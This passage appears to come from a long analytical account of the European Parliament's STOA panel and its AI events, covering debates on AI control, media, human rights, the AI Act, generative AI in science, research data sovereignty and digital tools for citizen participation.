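Three of the four essayists treated control over advanced AI as a real problem. Brundage called solving it essential in the long run, and Metzinger asked when researchers should stop work on self-improving systems that were not reliably aligned with human values. In her foreword, however, Giménez Barbat warned politicians against legislating on problems that do not exist, and presented Bentley's view that the existential threat is a myth as established. She cited Häggström only for an estimate of AI's economic value and left out most of the case for concern.

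Boucher and Lawrie were more even-handed but vaguer. They concluded that a rational position would lie somewhere between "unbridled optimism" and "crippling fear", and that people should keep discussing the matter. This is reasonable, but it does not help a reader choose between Bentley's certainty and Häggström's argument for precaution.

### The annual lectures

A month after the workshop, STOA devoted its annual lecture to "Media in the age of artificial intelligence". The research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, told the audience to fear incompetent machines rather than intelligent ones. According to *How should we manage media in the age of artificial intelligence?* (Boucher, Kritikos and Lawrie, 2017), this echoed the October discussions, though only one side of them.

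Nello Cristianini, professor of AI at Bristol, was the main speaker on 21 November 2017. He explained that developers train algorithms on "data in the wild", material that people produce for other purposes, and that this had led to discrimination. People could not function without the online system, he said, yet it could monitor what they did. He welcomed the right to an explanation of automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation, but feared that companies would reduce it to another box to tick, as they had done with cookies.

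The panel that followed included speakers from Google and Facebook. Michiel Kolman, of the publisher Elsevier, said that such companies had a duty to help people avoid poor information. Richard Allan of Facebook asked why people accept spam filters but object to filters for other content, and whether industry or government should lead the fight against fake news. Andreas Vlachos, a researcher at Sheffield, said that fact-checkers should check facts but perhaps leave estimates and opinions alone. This distinction helps to answer Allan's question about filters, because a filter for false news can easily remove an opinion, while hardly anyone defends spam as one.

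The lecture of 4 December 2018, "Quantum technologies, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity", dealt much less with AI than its title suggests. Pataki and Molinari (2019) reported that the physicist Anton Zeilinger explained how quantum computers could solve certain problems much faster than ordinary ones. Esther Wojcicki, an American teacher and journalist, wanted pupils to spend a fifth of their time on joint projects, using smartphones and other technology. AI had received more attention that morning at a conference of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, where Kaili led a session on how AI interacts with quantum technology and blockchain.

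On 9 December 2020, Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, gave the online lecture "Digital human rights and the future of democracy". *Surveillance capitalism and Europe's moral duty to shape a human-centric digital future* (Kritikos, 2021) recounts that she accused technology companies of an "epistemic coup": they take records of private experience through mechanisms people cannot see, turn them into predictions of behaviour, and sell the predictions. The companies therefore know far more about people than people know about them, which gives the companies power. Zuboff wanted laws that apply at the point where companies first extract data, and legal recognition of "epistemic rights".

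The other speakers made less sweeping claims. Margaritis Schinas, a Vice-President of the Commission, wanted to invest in people rather than in technologies or infrastructure. Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping, stressed education and explainable AI. Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, said legal institutions could protect the social foundations of democracy.

The Commission published its proposals for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act a few days later. Zuboff saw them as a chance for democracies to take back control. The final laws restrict some uses of personal data, such as showing children advertising based on profiling, and limit how the largest platforms may combine data from different services. Neither law imposes a general ban on collecting behavioural data, the practice she mainly criticised.

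Later annual lectures turned to other subjects, such as RNA technology in 2023 and academic freedom in the United States.

### From human rights to risk assessment

On 20 March 2019, before the Commission had proposed any law on AI, STOA held a workshop on AI and human rights with the Parliament's civil liberties committee. *Is artificial intelligence a human rights issue?* (Kritikos, 2019), written before the workshop, listed the rights at stake, including privacy, freedom of expression, the right to work and access to public services. It also noted that there was no established method for tracking the harm AI does to human rights. Legislators would need such a method before basing a law on that harm.

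Ekkehard Ernst of the International Labour Organization prepared slides on AI and inequality, *Humans vs machines* (Ernst, 2019), for a STOA workshop on the same date. He showed how employment had shifted between high-, medium- and low-skilled jobs. On whether to be afraid of AI, he quoted a company founder who contrasted power-hungry neural networks with a brain that "runs on a slice of bread". This comparison of efficiency doesn't address the risk to jobs, since an inefficient machine can still replace a worker.

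The workshop "The future of artificial intelligence for Europe" took place on 29 January 2020, three weeks before the Commission published its White Paper on AI, the policy document that preceded the AI Act. Kaili opened it by asking how Europe could gain control over its digital technology without protectionism. She described a battle between supporters of cross-border rules and supporters of local solutions.

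Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for digital policy, gave the main speech. Kritikos (2020), in *Artificial intelligence made in Europe*, reported that she wanted caution with high-risk uses, especially in healthcare and transport, and more openness about what AI systems can and cannot do. MEPs asked her about data ownership, privacy, cybersecurity and how to attract talent. Vestager called AI a race, but mainly one to serve citizens well. In a note on metaphors the following year, Boucher criticised the language of an AI race.

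Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, compared AI to a beast that needs taming and called for flexible rules in proportion to the risk. Anthony Gooch of the OECD said the use of the technology matters rather than the technology itself, and called for a transparent and inclusive process for building ethical principles into AI systems.

Kritikos recorded no open quarrel between them, but their positions on data were in some tension. Vestager wanted common European data spaces, which would make data easier to share. Renda wanted the EU to reconsider its open-data policies for AI, so that those who create value also profit from it. Open data can help a small European company, but a much larger foreign one can use the same data. They would have had to work out who gets access and on what terms, which Kritikos's account does not cover.

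The panellists agreed that regulation should start with a thorough assessment of risk and a review of existing EU law. This was the most important outcome, since the AI Act also imposes different duties according to risk. But they left hard questions open, including who measures the risk, how much is acceptable and which uses should be illegal.

The reported consensus also calls for some caution, because the European Science-Media Hub's *Does artificial intelligence threaten human rights* (2019) had used almost the same words about the earlier human rights workshop, describing a "consensus" that AI poses "a wide range of new risks". The speakers may well have agreed both times, but a standard phrase is weak evidence of how far they agreed or what they disputed.

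Kaili closed the January event by announcing the Centre for Artificial Intelligence. STOA later co-organised the Athens Roundtables on AI and the rule of law in November 2020 and December 2021, alongside The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. STOA also held a workshop on public perceptions of AI on 14 November 2022.

### Did STOA influence the AI Act?

In June 2024 the European Science-Media Hub stated that STOA's work had been "feeding the discussions" in the Parliament that led to the AI Act. It went further on five other laws, including the Data Act and the Digital Services Act, calling STOA's work "fundamental" in preparing the discussions on them. These are not outside assessments, since Kaili and another MEP launched the Hub at the 2017 annual lecture, partly to spread knowledge that STOA produces.

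The timing fits the claim, since STOA held the January 2020 workshop more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. In an inventory of the Parliament's research on AI, STOA (2021) listed four of its own studies from March to June 2020, on AI ethics, data protection and policy. MEPs could have used both the workshop and these studies.

Vestager's presence is limited evidence that STOA influenced the Commission. The White Paper was due three weeks later, so she probably came to explain a policy that the Commission had largely settled. STOA speakers Metzinger, Renda, Heintz and Yeung also had a more direct way to influence the Commission, as members of its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in 2019. Any of their ideas that reached the Act may have done so through that group rather than through STOA.

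The link to the Parliament's own negotiators is also weak. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache led its work on the Act, but Kritikos names neither in his accounts of the January 2020 workshop and that year's annual lecture. Ibán García del Blanco and Axel Voss, the rapporteurs for two resolutions that asked the Commission for laws on AI ethics and liability, spoke at STOA's meeting with the OECD network in December 2020. The Parliament had already adopted both resolutions that October. The studies in the same inventory that most closely match those resolutions came from the Parliament's European Added Value unit, not from STOA.

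The Hub cites no amendment, committee report or MEP's testimony to support its statement. Any of these could show that a STOA study or event led someone to change the text. It is plausible that STOA helped MEPs understand the subject, but without such evidence there is no good reason to credit it with particular provisions.

The same applies to the danger that Häggström described in 2017. The preamble to the final Act mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent among the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models, and legislators added them during the negotiations, when ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to the technology. The Hub wrote in 2024 that STOA was still watching generative AI, but it did not name an event on loss of control.

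## Workshops on AI in science, health and public participation

In 2025 and 2026, STOA held workshops on how AI was affecting scientific research and how it might help citizens take part in EU policymaking. The science workshop led to a study, while the workshop on citizen participation followed from a study STOA had already published.

### The workshop on generative AI in science

On 29 April 2025, STOA held a three-hour workshop on generative AI and scientific development. In the official programme, the European Parliament's *Generative AI and scientific development* (2025), each half has a 20-minute speech by a professor, then 55 minutes for four panellists and questions. Lina Gálvez, a Spanish Social Democrat and STOA Vice-Chair, opened the event with five minutes of remarks and had another ten minutes at the end. The workshop was in English, without interpretation.

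STOA wrote in the programme that the number of scientific papers was already growing before generative AI spread, and that researchers who misuse language models to write papers are adding to the growth. It was concerned that scientists could eventually be unable to keep up, and would then depend on AI to summarise papers and even to review them before publication. The same could happen with grant applications, until AI systems mostly exchange text with each other.

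The European Science-Media Hub's *Generative AI in science* (2025), published six days earlier, gave estimates that language models had helped to write at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, and that chatbots had substantially changed 17% of peer-review reports. Researchers arrived at the second figure by looking for words that chatbots use often, such as "commendable" and "meticulous", in 146,000 reviews from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. This method can be used to estimate how common the practice is, but it cannot prove that a chatbot wrote a particular review.

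The table gives each outside speaker's main point. The eight panellists' points come from *Generative AI and scientific development*, García Higuera's (2025) summary of the event. The two keynote speakers' points come from what they told the Hub beforehand.

| Speaker | Affiliation | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Serge Belongie (keynote) | University of Copenhagen | AI is useful to scientists who understand it and wasteful in other hands |
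| Maria Cristina Russo | European Commission, research department | The Commission aims to mobilise €200 billion for AI and is preparing a strategy for AI in science |
| Francesca Campolongo | Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | The EU is strong in AI research but turns too little of it into innovation |
| Ana García Robles | Big Data Value Association | Policy on competitiveness should consider both small and large companies |
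| Wijnand IJsselsteijn | Eindhoven University of Technology | AI and data science are bound up with psychology |
| Sonia Contera (keynote) | University of Oxford | AI is making a broken system of scientific publishing worse |
| Lex Bouter | Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam | The debate should concentrate on research integrity |
| Anita de Waard | Elsevier | Universities and companies should work together to make research more trustworthy and reproducible |
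| Sebastián Ventura Soto | University of Córdoba | New AI methods can also help with the problems AI causes |
| Elizabeth Gadd | Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment | Institutions need better ways to measure the quality of research |

Five of the ten worked at universities and two for the Commission. The others came from an industry association, a publisher and a coalition that wants to reform research assessment. Nobody represented a company that builds leading AI models, although Google and Facebook had sent speakers to STOA's annual lecture in 2017. Contera had warned that researchers who upload unpublished proposals to a chatbot may be giving away their ideas without knowing the terms. A developer could have told MEPs what it stores and whether it trains models on that material.

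Belongie told the Hub that language models let a molecular biologist with no background in computer science write useful code for drug discovery. He also feared a flood of "AI slop", such as fake conference papers and invented data. He called the complete automation of science "still science fiction". That judgement soon became outdated, as AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics with very little human direction by late 2026.

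Contera, a physicist, said that about 15% of generative AI output is wrong. No single figure can be right, because error rates depend on the model and the task. She argued much more convincingly that scientists publish as many papers as they can because they get credit for the number, and that overworked reviewers hand those papers to ChatGPT. Even if every paper were free of errors, there could still be too many to read. Better measures of research, which Gadd called for, would address this incentive directly, whereas a rule about disclosing AI use would not.

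During the questions, Ana Vasconcelos, a Portuguese centre-right MEP, raised the problem of fake publications and asked how reliably anyone can detect manipulation by AI. García Higuera recorded no answer in his summary. He also wrongly gave the funding for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, as €20 million, when the Commission had announced €20 billion.

### From the workshop to a study

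Gálvez ended the workshop by announcing a STOA study on open science and the effects of generative AI on scientific exchange. She said that the Commission was already doing good work to promote AI in science, so STOA would complement it by studying the effects.

The study team used the workshop as evidence. For the *STOA Workshop Summary*, a working document, they went through the recording, collected the panellists' statements and sorted them under seven headings, from social to demographic. According to the team, Ventura Soto and IJsselsteijn were concerned that AI makes scientific language and argument more uniform and so reduces dissent. García Higuera's summary leaves this concern out. The team also did desk research and asked researchers, publishers, funders and journalists, among others, to write scenarios for the mid-2030s.

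Julia Prieß-Buchheit, a professor at Kiel University who coordinated the study, had a ten-minute slot to speak about AI at a STOA workshop on research integrity on 10 June. The European Parliament's programme, *The future of European research*, gives no year but lists her study as forthcoming, which suggests 2026. Most of the other speakers dealt with research integrity more generally, including Maura Hiney of University College Dublin, who gave the keynote, and Bert Seghers, who leads a European network of research integrity offices. Gálvez, the MEP involved in the subject since the first workshop, again gave the closing remarks.

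Prieß-Buchheit was due to present the study to the STOA Panel in Strasbourg on 9 July 2026, and it was to be published in August. She described its conclusions in an interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *Shaping the future of open science in Europe* (2026). Of the five priority risks the team identified, she considered unequal access the most serious. Even when a paper is free to read, researchers need skills, computing infrastructure and the means to check results to make use of it. If only a few institutions have these, AI will make scientific exchange faster but less equal.

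Her main safeguard was transparency. She argued that researchers should show which data, methods and tools they used and who is responsible, so that others can trace how they reached a result. She thought plausible information that nobody can verify was more dangerous than obvious falsehood. She also opposed leaving the matter unregulated, because various actors would then make the rules themselves.

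Transparency helps with honest researchers, who may not know what they should disclose. It does much less about paper mills, which sell authorship of fraudulent papers, because they can invent a record of the work as easily as the work itself. It also has a technical limit, since researchers can name the model that wrote a summary but usually cannot explain why it left something out. The Hub had favoured disclosure over bans before the 2025 workshop, so the study confirmed an idea already under discussion.

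Prieß-Buchheit described the study as preparation for Parliament rather than a forecast, so MEPs should judge it by whether its options are useful when a relevant law comes up, such as the one setting up the next EU research programme.

### Who controls research data

On 1 October 2025, between the science workshop and the study, STOA held a round table on data sovereignty in research. It covered databases rather than AI, but AI tools for science also depend on data. The European Science-Media Hub's *Transparent and accessible global data critical for European researchers* (2025), an interview with the keynote speaker, Thomas Hartung, introduced the concern that European researchers rely on foreign and commercial databases in fields such as health and climate, and could lose access for political reasons.

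According to Science|Business' *Dependence on foreign data infrastructure threatens EU research, Parliament hears* (2025), Signe Ratso, a Commission official who negotiates other countries' participation in the EU's research programme, said this dependence had already affected public health and climate modelling. Klaus Tochtermann promised that the European Open Science Cloud, a project to connect research data across Europe, would "ensure data sovereignty". Mehmet Toral, of the publisher Frontiers, argued in InPublishing's *Frontiers urges action at European Parliament* that how people govern, share and reuse data matters more than where it is stored.

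Toral's distinction is useful, because a database on a European server can still be closed to European researchers. But he and Tochtermann also had a stake in the issue. Frontiers publishes open-access journals, and Tochtermann is president of EOSC-A, the association behind the cloud. EOSC-A linked his appearance to its efforts to reach decision-makers while the EU was discussing its next long-term budget. It reported that 25 MEPs attended. Attendance figures for STOA events are rare, and this one is high for a specialised subject, since the Panel itself has only 27 members.

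### Earlier workshops on health, land and finance

STOA held workshops on the use of AI in medical diagnosis (7 February 2019), in managing land with data from space (23 February 2021) and in dealing with climate risk in finance (9 November 2021).

STOA returned to medicine on 11 February 2022, this time with a workshop to present a study. The programme (European Parliament, 2022) lists a talk on the findings by Karim Lekadir, a researcher in Barcelona, followed by a panel on digital health during the Covid-19 pandemic. STOA published the study, *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (European Parliament, 2022), in June. It covers the risks of AI as well as its potential benefits, including better diagnosis and more efficient use of doctors' time. MEPs at the workshop therefore heard the findings four months before the final report came out, and could still raise objections.

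### The study on citizen participation

In May 2026, STOA published a study of digital tools that let citizens contribute to policy. Bådum, Ladegaard and colleagues (2026), in *EU civic engagement*, worked in three phases:

1. They reviewed the literature and mapped the available tools. From more than 110 candidates they kept 94, just over half of them European. AI models made a first analysis, which the researchers checked, and the team then sorted the tools by ten functions, such as surveys, petitions and joint writing.
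2. They chose eleven cases in which an institution had used one of the tools. For each, they analysed the software, researched what had happened and interviewed people with different interests in the process.
3. They discussed the preliminary findings with European experts at an online workshop, which also considered where AI might lead.

| Tool | Place, date and subject | What the tool was for |
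|---|---|---|
| European Citizens' Initiative | EU, 2025: regional equality and cultures | Petition |
| Public Consultations and Feedback | EU, 2025: nuclear research programme | Survey |
| Decidim | EU, from 2021: Conference on the Future of Europe | Proposals and comments |
| Stanford Online Deliberation Platform | Taiwan, 2024: information integrity | Video discussion and processing of results |
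| Consider.it | Seattle, 2015–2018: affordable housing | Forum and surveys |
| Ethelo | Prince George, Canada, 2023: city budget | Budget simulation and survey |
| Panoramic AI | France, 2022–2023: end-of-life care | Information |
| GoVocal | Vienna, 2022: climate | Petition and survey |
| Consul | Aarhus, Denmark, 2023–2024: local projects | Budget simulation and petition |
| Cap Collectif | France, 2019: national debate | Survey, information and forum |
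| DeliberAIde | Siegen-Wittgenstein, Germany, 2024: social planning | Transcripts and summaries |

Consul and Ethelo both let residents divide up a budget, but Consul follows the majority while Ethelo searches for the decision that meets the least resistance. The same residents could therefore end up with a different budget depending on which tool their town uses.

Many of the difficulties did not come from the software. Seattle had 1,100 users on its platform but also held more than 198 community meetings and canvassed over 10,000 households, and it had no obvious way to weigh these different kinds of contribution. Vienna switched off comments because moderating them would have taken too much work. In France, people who distrusted the government but had no objection to the Cap Collectif platform it used set up their own copy, with open questions in place of the official closed ones.

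Bådum and colleagues thought AI had changed participation very little so far. It was mostly used in the background, for instance to group comments or translate text. One exception was Panoramic AI, which participants use directly to find verified information. Bådum and colleagues thought this kind of use had already shown its value, but they were more doubtful about automatic moderators. The Stanford platform can manage who speaks and detect abusive language, but it does not question people about their reasons as a good human moderator would.

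Their conclusion that the technology was still too immature is open to doubt. The cases in which AI was most prominent date from 2022 to 2024, and the team finished writing in January 2026, so they mostly judged models much weaker than those available when MEPs discussed the study. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), published in July, is more optimistic. It describes "tremendous potential" for wider inclusion and meaningful deliberation, depending on how people use the technology.

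The study ends with ten policy options:

1. Decide in advance what influence citizens will have and how policymakers will deal with the results.
2. Strengthen the existing EU rules on participation, for example with a permanent forum in the Parliament.
3. Involve citizens at several stages, from setting the agenda to evaluating a law.
4. Adopt quality standards, such as those of the OECD.
5. Choose whether one EU institution or several should be responsible.
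6. Choose between online participation, digital support for meetings, and a mixture.
7. Build one narrow tool, one broad tool, a modular tool or several separate ones.
8. Match each function to a purpose, such as surveys for large numbers and video calls for discussion.
9. Develop new uses of AI, adopt those that already work, or wait for others to solve the problems.
10. Settle the technical questions of devices, identification and data protection.

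Options 6, 7 and 9 leave the choice open, as STOA's policy options are meant to. The first four are in effect recommendations, because the authors consider a clear mandate and a link to actual decisions necessary for any tool to work.

### Whether technology is the bottleneck

Bjørn Bedsted, one of the study's authors, spoke at STOA's workshop on "Civic AI in the EU" on 9 June 2026. In *Digital technology and artificial intelligence*, Schröter (2026) reported a disagreement about what holds participation back.

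Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, was the most optimistic about technology. He wanted AI to help citizens understand how the EU makes decisions and to help institutions understand citizens. He said the EU had to act itself because large companies focused on profit dominate the digital sector. Marco Cappato, founder of the citizens' movement Eumans, also pressed for more digitalisation. He cited an Italian campaign on euthanasia that had to collect signatures on paper in front of a public official, although digital signatures exist.

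Bedsted replied that institutional conditions matter far more than tools. Peter Mechels, of the Fedivariety project, agreed, saying that even perfect platforms would not solve the problem. Institutions have to give citizens' contributions a real mandate and show citizens what came of them, or the result is "democratic theatre".

Cappato's example supports Bedsted and Mechels's argument more than his own, because Italy had the technology for digital signatures but its rules required paper. The European Citizens' Initiative also supports their argument. People can already sign an initiative online, but it needs a million signatures, which few people can collect without an organisation behind them, and Bådum and colleagues found it hard to follow what happens to a successful petition.

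Bådum and colleagues looked at only one use of each tool, and nobody ran the same consultation with and without a firm commitment from the institution, so their conclusion depends heavily on interviews and earlier research. Technology can also be an obstacle for some people. Most tools require a lot of reading and writing, and real-time speech translation, which would let citizens from different countries talk to each other, had no success story in this field.

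Bedsted had a more fundamental objection to one of Benifei's hopes. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Can digital tools revive European democracy?* (2026), he argued that when AI summarises what citizens think, they lose their part in working out a common position. By the same logic, he said, AI could replace elected politicians. More accurate summaries would not resolve this objection, because it is about who decides.

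However, the objection applies more to citizens' assemblies than to ordinary consultations. Thousands of people who send separate comments to the Commission do not negotiate with each other, and somebody has to summarise their comments anyway. AI could do that without taking a decision away from anyone, provided that officials check the summary and citizens can challenge it.

STOA had also raised the need for institutional commitment before. Bådum and colleagues cite a 2018 STOA study that named a clear link to a formal decision as a condition for successful digital participation. The EU has since held the Conference on the Future of Europe and several citizens' panels, but Bådum and colleagues were still asking for that link in their new study eight years later.
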